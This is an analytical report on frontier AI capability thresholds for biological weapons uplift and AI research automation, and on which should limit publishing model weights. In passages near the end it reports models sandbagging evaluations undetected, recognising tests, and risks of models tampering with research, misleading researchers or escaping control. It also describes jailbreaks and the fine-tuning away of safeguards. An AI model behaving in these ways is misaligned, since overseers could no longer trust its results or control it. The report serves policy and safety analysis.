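# Whether biological uplift or AI research automation thresholds are crossed first, and which should limit open release

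## The two thresholds and what open release changes

Developers of the most capable AI models publish lists of abilities that would call for stronger protection, along with how they will respond if a model has one. Two of those abilities are helping someone make a biological weapon and doing the work of AI research. This report examines which of the two models will reach first, and which should stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model. The answers could differ. Models might be able to help someone make a biological weapon years before they can do the work of AI research, but the AI research ability might still give a developer better grounds to withhold weights.

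The usual name for such a level is a capability threshold. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its thresholds as "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a given level of ability, then the company brings in stricter safeguards, for example against misuse or theft of the weights. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is if it is clearly ahead and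 cannot yet argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if all its rivals at the same level of ability can make such an argument and it has not matched their precautions. Both promises apply only to the research-automation threshold, not to the biological ones.

OpenAI has kept firmer language. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment at the "High" level, and during development too at the "Critical" level, whatever the plans for release.

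### How the developers word them

| Developer and document | Threshold | Wording | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Biological, lower | Significant help for people "with basic technical backgrounds" in making and using weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Keep or improve the existing "ASL-3" protections |
| Same | Biological, upper | Models "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits novel weapons | Equally strong protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers |
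| Same | Research automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic sees or expects "double the rate of progress" through automation | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, reports under outside review |
| OpenAI, framework version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment |
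| Same | Biological, Critical | Models "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the engineering cycle of a threat with no human involved | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Same | Research automation, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", against a 2024 baseline | Security controls |
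| Same | Research automation, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest, since the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August, according to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (12 November 2026). Another revision may follow. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering changes meant to preserve human control over the development of its frontier models. OpenAI's framework is older, but the company was still grading models against its High and Critical levels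 in August 2026.

The two companies nearly agree on biology. Their lower thresholds concern novices and known weapons, and their upper ones concern experts and new weapons. Both companies also cover chemical weapons. For Anthropic's upper threshold, the weapon must be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The users are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the model replaces a specialist with expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have.

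OpenAI and Anthropic both measure against fixed baselines, which matters for open release. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, a developer's own model still exceeds the threshold by the same amount. But the marginal risk of releasing it, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, may have shrunk a great deal.

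The companies' thresholds for research automation, however, are set at very different levels. OpenAI's High level is reached when a model gives every researcher the equivalent of a strong assistant, regardless of how much faster AI then improves. Anthropic used to have a roughly similar threshold. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy notes that in March 2025 it split its research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and one for dramatically accelerating the rate of "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The entry-level threshold has no counterpart in version 3.4 of the policy, although Anthropic concedes there that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

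The current threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not yield twice the progress. The doubled pace must also exceed both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

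Applying that last condition in July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down, so that the overall pace stayed flat. A company could therefore rely very heavily on AI researchers and still be below the threshold.

OpenAI's Critical level is higher still, at least by its measure of pace, which requires progress in a fifth of the time, or at five times the speed. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, that would compress five years of ninefold scale-up into one, for a total of 9⁵, or roughly 59,000-fold. The comparison is loose because the two companies use different baselines, but a developer could comfortably exceed Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's. (OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research-scientist agent, doesn't require measuring pace.)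 A claim that the research-automation threshold has or hasn't been crossed is unclear unless it specifies the developer and the level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, at version 3.0 since September 2025, differs from the others in the type of threshold it sets as well as the level, at least for cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the three companies in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and found that Google DeepMind ties its cyber threshold to an outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI ties its own to what the model can do. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. For research automation, the researchers think a common floor is achievable. They propose quantifying AI progress, fitting a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it, and they argue that such a floor already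 fits the language of all three companies. Developers have found it easier to agree on wording for biology, but the researchers could not derive a defensible number there because the evidence was too thin.

### Reached, treated as reached, not reached

A developer that has tested a model can come to one of three findings, and press coverage tends to blur them.

"Not reached" means the developer thinks it can show that the model falls short. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Such a case can be quite weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer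 measure improvement, and the finding relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Anthropic wrote that month that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

When a developer must show that a model is below a threshold, there will inevitably be cases where it cannot do so but has not established that the model is above the threshold either. The developer then treats the threshold as reached and applies the stronger safeguards. The usual wording for this finding is "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used in August 2026 about Critical cyber capabilities. The phrase describes the developer's evidence as much as the model. Better tests could place the model above or below the threshold without any change in what it can do.

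Calling a threshold "reached" means positively determining that it has been met, and no developer is known to have done this for research automation before November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended the registration statement for its stock-market listing on 10 November, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported. In the amendment, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones. In its documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

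These two statements are compatible, because the definition lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. But outsiders have little to check the expectation against, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Some coverage went further than the determination. The headline of *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, on the Romanian site Playtech, describes an alarm over AI able to improve itself, although the article explains that the decision does not mean AI has acquired that ability.

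A biological finding concerns a particular model, whose weights a developer can publish or keep, whereas Anthropic's November finding concerns the course of a company's research. Even if that finding is correct, it doesn't establish whether any existing model is safe to put online.

### What changes when the weights are public

Most of the protections that developers attach to their thresholds depend on the model staying on the developer's own computers. For example, the plan that Anthropic published in October 2024 for its ASL-3 safeguards has four layers. Access controls tailor the safeguards to the type of user. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, screen prompts and answers in real time. Slower monitoring checks the traffic afterwards. A response team looks for new jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and retrains the classifiers against them.

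None of these safeguards apply to a person running downloaded weights on their own hardware. The developer cannot see the prompts, and there is no account to close. When someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can fix its own service and publish an improved model, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks, and that it had compared the system's results against its biological-weapons classifiers with those of outside bounty hunters. This work is useful for a hosted model, but a person running open weights may have no classifier to get past.

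Some protection does travel with the weights, chiefly a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Users can strip this out by fine-tuning, that is, by training the model further on examples of their choosing. Anterola and colleagues list copying, fine-tuning, the removal of safety layers and integration into autonomous tools as the ways in which open release can amplify exposure. They put this into a simple model. For each route to harm,

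expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

AI's contribution is the difference between this quantity with and without AI, summed over all routes. That contribution is then multiplied by an "exposure scalar" for how the model is released. The scalar is 1 for public access through the developer's own service and below 1 for restricted access. Mythos 5.2 falls in the restricted category, since Observer describes it as available only to vetted organisations. For open weights, the scalar can be above 1.

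Nobody has measured how much worse open weights might be for misuse. Anterola and colleagues describe their release scalars as illustrative guesses and rate the evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their calibration. Their model clearly explains why open weights might be worse, but it is not evidence of the size of the difference. They also leave research automation out of the calculation because it has no single route to harm that they could multiply through.

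Open release also changes what a developer has to test. Testers of a hosted model can reasonably measure what users get out of it with the safeguards running. If the weights will be published, testers need to estimate the most that a skilled person could extract after modifying the model, so they have to fine-tune it themselves and do it well. Under a general standard that Anthropic set in 2024, which fits here, testing should match the effort expected of adversaries and include some estimate of how later research might raise the same model's performance. A bad estimate for a hosted model can be corrected at the next assessment, a few months later. Once the weights are published, adversaries have as long as they like and can use techniques that did not exist when the testers finished.

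Open release affects the two hazards differently. In notes from May 2025, Anthropic said that for biology it feared large numbers of users gaining access to unguarded models, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. For research automation, it feared AI systems carrying out sabotage from inside the company, which generally did not require anyone to steal weights. Publishing the weights of a biologically capable model directly gives many users unguarded access, while the sabotage could happen without any release.

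Those notes predate the current research threshold, and Anthropic has since broadened its concern. It now recommends that any developer past that threshold protect its weights even against thieves backed by leading states, a standard it equates roughly with "SL4", a security grade from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI lists security controls as its only response to the High level of research automation. Neither company's threshold table mentions publishing weights. But publishing them would defeat a promise to protect them from theft, so the security requirements in effect already limit open release, for research automation as well as for biology.

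## What developers decided about each model, 2025 to 2026

Biology came first by about eighteen months, according to the developers' own findings. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards against biological misuse because it could not show that the model was below the lower biological threshold. No developer seems to have declared a research-automation threshold reached until November 2026. Anthropic disclosed its determination on 10 November, and OpenAI announced on 17 November that a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, met its High level. Cyber capability had already passed both by then, since OpenAI had rated a model Critical, its top level, for cyberattacks in September.

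Most of these findings come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models. The table lists the main findings, drawn from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The GPT-6.2 findings come from the card as quoted in thezvi's newsletter commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

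| Model and developer | Date | Biological finding | Research-automation finding | In the developer's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic | May 2025 | Lower threshold treated as reached | Not reached | "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI | July and August 2025 | High, treated as reached | Below High | "we have chosen to take a precautionary approach" (on GPT-5) |
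| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | February 2026 | ASL-3 protections kept | Not reached | "becoming increasingly difficult" (on ruling out research automation) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, OpenAI | Mid-2026 | High, treated as reached | Below High | "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement" |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | High safeguards applied | Below High | "still being below our indicative threshold for High capability" (on one research test) |
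| GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Meets High | Below High | "does not reach the High threshold" (on research automation) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Meets High | Meets High | "the first model we are deploying externally that meets the High threshold" |

OpenAI calls research automation "AI Self-Improvement." GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to meet the High level in this category, so the earlier OpenAI models in the table must have fallen short of it.

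### Claude Opus 4 and the first precaution

Anthropic had largely decided to be cautious before it knew how capable Opus 4 would be. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far enough below the lower biological threshold to release under its ordinary protections, known as ASL-2. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real work of making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. After that launch, it decided to put its next top model under the stricter ASL-3 protections, whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before its policy required them, and expected to fix problems along the way. The use of ASL-3 in May 2025 therefore reflects a choice about timing as well as a change in capability.

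The test results gave Anthropic more reason for caution. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, including some about acquiring viruses. It also showed more concerning behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers, who try to draw dangerous help out of a model. Some of Anthropic's outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before. It was also better at using tools and completing tasks with many steps. Claude Sonnet 4, a related model, improved more modestly, and Anthropic did not think it came near the threshold.

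None of this established that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4's help. Anthropic had consulted biosecurity specialists, including people from Deloitte and the research group SecureBio, about what making one involves. They described long processes that take a lot of knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have one or more steps where people get stuck. Most of what an AI model could contribute would come through repeated exchanges over a long period. A better score on a proxy task is some evidence that a model could give such sustained help, but it falls far short of demonstrating it.

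Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold when it released the model. It said this takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold, and that it might return to ASL-2 if Opus 4 fell short. Fourteen months later, its policy still called for keeping or improving the ASL-3 protections, which had begun as a provisional measure and were now standard.

The classifiers in the new safeguards at first covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was worried about universal jailbreaks, which would let someone get help reliably through a whole project. It was not trying to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Its testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which it says it fixed.

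When it announced the decision, Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights, mainly by sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to move a lot of data, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft in time to block it.

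Anthropic did not cite research automation as a reason for these precautions. It judged that Opus 4 fell short of the entry-level research threshold the company still had at the time. Its policy also required it to check whether Opus 4 needed the even stricter ASL-4 protections, and it concluded that the model did not.

### OpenAI's biological findings

OpenAI took the same kind of precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and in August with GPT-5. It said it did not have "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards.

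Not all leading developers held this view yet. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025, as below the company's own biological threshold.

OpenAI's language later became firmer. In mid-2026 it was still "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High, but in the GPT-6.2 card it wrote that it had "determined" both new models meet the High biological threshold. Better test scores don't seem to explain the change, at least not between the last two generations, since the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's tests for the High level, according to thezvi.

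The size of biology's lead over research automation depends on what counts as crossing a threshold. Measured from the first precaution, biology led by sixteen months at OpenAI. If a threshold is crossed only when the developer says that a model meets it, the lead was a few months at most. OpenAI stopped qualifying its statements about biology sometime between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the model it found to meet the High level for research automation.

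OpenAI has not rated any of these models Critical for biology, but it is preparing for one that might be. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a two-day workshop where 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped OpenAI identify where an expert attacker would most need assistance. The areas they identified were coming up with the idea, designing something new, laboratory work, operations and laboratory automation. OpenAI is also writing four detailed scenarios to plan its safeguards around. It used three for the High level.

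Outside testers disagreed about how much closer GPT-6.2 Astra had come to the Critical level. thezvi reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. OpenAI's own tests for the Critical level showed a small net gain. thezvi doubts that the models belong at Critical, though not with much confidence.

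### How firmly developers ruled out research automation

Anthropic had become less confident about research automation by February 2026, when it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace entry-level researchers. This was weak evidence for an important judgement. Employees know the work well, but a survey that small can easily miss a change, and respondents may differ widely on what replacing a colleague would involve.

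Critics say that Anthropic has loosened its commitments as its models have come close to triggering them, and the dates lend some support to this. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause in the same month that it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed the entry-level threshold, the ability to do a junior researcher's job. By July it had dropped that threshold too, so it no longer had to argue with each release that Claude fell below it. The only remaining test was a doubled pace of progress, which is much harder to meet.

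Anthropic replies that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on. This is a reasonable argument against promising to pause alone, but it doesn't explain why the company should stop tracking whether its models can do entry-level research. A better defence of stopping is that automating junior work matters mainly if it speeds up AI progress, which the newer threshold is meant to measure directly.

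On biology, Anthropic took precautions before it had to and kept them. In November it also declared the newer AI research threshold met, which suggests it had not designed the threshold to be unreachable. But the declaration had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic, because its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

In the summary of its findings on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that none of the three models reached High and expressed no such doubts. It had replaced some of its tests by then. One older test was close to saturation, and another turned out to contain problems that could not be solved under the test conditions.

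The new tests put GPT-6 Astra fairly close to OpenAI's High threshold. One test asks models to debug failed OpenAI experiments whose faults had taken experienced researchers hours or days to find. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of fixing 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its "indicative threshold" for High. A result just below the threshold deserved some attention because OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability.

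OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as below High is also hard to reconcile with how much work the company had already handed over to AI. Five days after the card appeared, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's claim that AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did. That sounds roughly like the mid-career engineer assistant in OpenAI's definition of High. The rating and the claim can both be true if the agents were mostly doing easier work than such an engineer would. But the claim suggests that GPT-6 Astra was only slightly below High, or that the tests were stricter than the definition.

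### Cyber capability reached OpenAI's top level first

Cyber capability advanced further than biology or research automation, although attention was on those two. OpenAI had assessed its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattacks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, citing test results and expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had designated at that level.

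OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human involvement. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

There is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra was a large step up, but it's less clear that it met this definition. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model found several unknown flaws in a hardened configuration of an operating system, and within 12 hours it had a working exploit that raised its privileges on the machine. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the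 seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may distinguish "hardened" from "fully hardened" differently. If they don't, OpenAI's finding rests mainly on its own tests.

OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra two days after the designation, on 3 September, as a hosted model with extra safeguards. Internally, it encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all use of the model with tools, and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet these requirements until the work complied.

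The trend continued with later models. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that OpenAI raised the rating of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected security teams, from High to Critical. Both GPT-6.2 models are also rated Critical. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It still could not break into a fully protected target.

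Cyber therefore complicates the question of whether biology or research automation crosses its threshold first. It was the first of the three to reach OpenAI's top level, moving from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in only a few weeks. By then, OpenAI had been applying precautionary safeguards for biology for about a year without any model reaching the top level in that area.

### The findings of November 2026

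In late September, between the two Astra releases, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's stated reasons did not include a newly crossed threshold for biology, research automation or cyberattacks.

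GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, with the High finding for research automation. OpenAI had gone from "below" to "meets" in under eleven weeks, and the cards show no intermediate stage at which it could not rule the threshold out. Biology, by contrast, had a long period of precaution. One likely reason is that research automation is easier for an AI company to test. The company can check whether a model finds the fault in the company's own failed experiments, but nobody can safely let a novice try to make a biological weapon.

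The finding still involved some judgement. thezvi points to a huge jump on one test, speeding up the training of a small language model. He thinks the tests as a group don't give a great picture by themselves, but are good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model. He also credits the company for admitting that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI's wording covers only models that it has released. It leaves open whether an unreleased one, perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra, had reached High earlier.

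Most of the dangers that OpenAI associates with this level arise inside the company. A model doing research could tamper with test results, generate bad training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, and undetected damage could carry over into later models. It might also obtain passwords or copies of model weights and run without permission. Before expanding internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research systems. It also built a central system called Control Room that monitors models and can stop them, Infobae reports. thezvi considers these steps better than nothing but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most.

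Infobae reports that ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users still got access to the model at launch, with tighter limits on cybersecurity help. OpenAI's framework requires only security controls at the High level of research automation, so the finding gave the company no reason under its own rules to withhold a hosted model.

Anthropic's determination a week earlier concerned the company's overall progress rather than a particular model. News reports differed on how far the company had gone. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, described an updated filing as a warning that Anthropic "may soon reach" the threshold. The article also relayed Anthropic's admission that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away and might fail to notice one in time in future. This gives some reason to treat its earlier "not reached" findings with caution, since they relied on the company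 itself noticing an acceleration.

It is also possible that Anthropic's progress sped up for reasons other than automation. thezvi notes that the company used to trail OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and that its Fable 5.2 is now about level with GPT-6.2 Astra. He suggests that a change in Anthropic's trend line could partly reflect the company catching up as it gained resources and shifted its focus. If that explains most of the change, it would undermine the finding, because the threshold requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the speed-up.

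The two November findings provide little support for each other. OpenAI found that one model is a good enough research assistant, while Anthropic expects the pace of AI progress to double. The first could easily be true without the second, for example if limited computing power held research back no matter how many capable assistants each researcher had.

Any remaining "not reached" finding also depends on models performing as well as they can when tested, and developers can no longer assume that they do. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it, although only in tests that pushed it to evade them. thezvi suspects that something similar explains GPT-6.2 Astra's flat biology scores. The disagreement between testers fits his suspicion,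 but it could equally have arisen because they used different tasks. If he is right, the upper biological threshold may be closer than OpenAI's scores suggest.

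## Three views of which threshold should limit open release

OpenAI's and Anthropic's security rules discourage publishing the weights of the most capable models, but neither company has tied the decision on whether to publish to a particular threshold.

Some arguments suggest that the biological uplift threshold should limit open release, and others point to the research automation threshold. A third group would judge each release by its marginal risk, which developers have used to decide whether to publish weights. The other two limits are more hypothetical. Nobody appears to have proposed either as a flat rule for open weights, so the cases for them below combine arguments that people made for related purposes.

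### The case for a biological limit

1. The best models have reached the lower biological threshold, or their developers cannot show otherwise, and open models are close behind. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts. Two Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

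2. The people this threshold concerns have few other ways to get such help. A state can hire biologists, but a novice acting alone usually can't. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, thinks that safeguards on models might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model: attackers who have no substitute for a capability gain nearly all of it from an open release, whereas well-resourced attackers might have stolen or bought access anyway.

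3. Using a downloaded model for this purpose takes little money or computing power. Guerra's team tested several open models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Only one capable group has to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that such a group can republish the stripped model for ordinary users to download and run. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

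4. One success could kill millions of people, and nobody could then recall either the weights or the pathogen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one at a time.

Therefore, a developer should publish a model's weights only if it can show that the model stays below the lower biological threshold even after skilled users modify it.

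The claim about computing power is weaker for the largest models. The developer of Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Tse and colleagues therefore think that the misuse risk from frontier open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The claim applies better to models small enough to run cheaply but still good enough at biology to pose a risk.

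The LessWrong forum essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* was written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It roughly estimates that open models past the lower threshold would kill about 100,000 more people a year, on average, than if nobody published such models and closed ones had good safeguards. Nearly all of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay puts at about 30 million deaths. It puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate needs a chance of about 0.3%, or some allowance for pandemics worse than COVID-19.

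At $1 million to $10 million per death, the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that open release brings economic benefits on that scale. The estimate depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another replied that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and mostly don't use them.

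Worry about AI-enabled terrorism is now fairly mainstream. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading developers and government AI institutes treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper about open models, identifies biosecurity as the most worrying consequence.

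Concrete proposals tend to be milder than a ban on publishing a model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, cites a 2024 proposal by Carter and colleagues to leave especially dual-use capabilities out of widely available models, particularly open ones. Accredited researchers could still use those capabilities after an identity check. *ABC-Bench* suggests something similar for agents. In every model, it would restrict help with evading the screening of DNA orders, but it would allow tiered access to help with designing DNA fragments and running laboratory robots. A developer could follow this advice and still publish a model if it removed the dangerous abilities and users could not easily restore them.

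Guerra also stops short of a blanket ban, preferring managed access, and she calls open models a central part of the AI ecosystem. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes her as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her assessment is calmer than the precautions at OpenAI and Anthropic might suggest, and it came three months before OpenAI determined that the GPT-6.2 models meet its High level for biology.

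### The case for a research-automation limit

This case depends on an upstream claim: research automation brings about all the other dangerous capabilities, so a limit there governs the rest.

1. AI systems that do AI research could make AI progress much faster. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems. Whether progress then accelerates depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress stays at the same rate, and above 1 it speeds up. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed there after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about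 18 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

2. Faster progress brings the other hazards sooner. Anterola and colleagues argue that it would worsen every misuse risk, because defenders would have to keep up with threats from ever newer models. They would take extra safety measures against a large acceleration even if nobody could establish that automation had caused it.

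3. Many defences can't speed up to match. In cybersecurity, Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. Biological defence needs factories and clinics. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that governments might not recognise a new threat in time to intervene or to coordinate with each other.

4. Publishing the weights gives the means of AI development to people who follow no safety policy. The nearest published argument is about theft. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that a stolen or escaped model could go on to improve itself or other systems in dangerous ways. Anyone who downloads published weights has what the thief would have had.

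Therefore a developer should not publish the weights of a model that has crossed the research-automation threshold, even if the model is harmless in biology.

A developer might also have to stop releasing weights some way short of the threshold, because users can improve a model after its release. A comment on the LessWrong post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta published in July 2024. By early 2025, anyone could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model by training it on about 1,000 worked examples. This had not been possible when the model came out. The commenter expects that people will be able to add research abilities to published models in the same way once the leading closed models have them.

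The LessWrong essay with the estimate of 100,000 deaths comes closest to stating this view for open weights. Despite that estimate, its author thinks publishing models past the lower biological threshold probably does more good than harm. The author thinks publication probably becomes harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy and sustain themselves without human help.

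The author reaches this conclusion by worrying even more about AI systems taking control from humans, which the essay considers roughly 30% likely. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study and modify capable systems, and they show the public what AI can do. If this makes a takeover even slightly less likely, the lives saved could outnumber those lost to bioterrorism. The result depends heavily on how much the outside research helps. One commenter saw little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's largest open models, and thought they mostly worked with much smaller ones. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain. It would also shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

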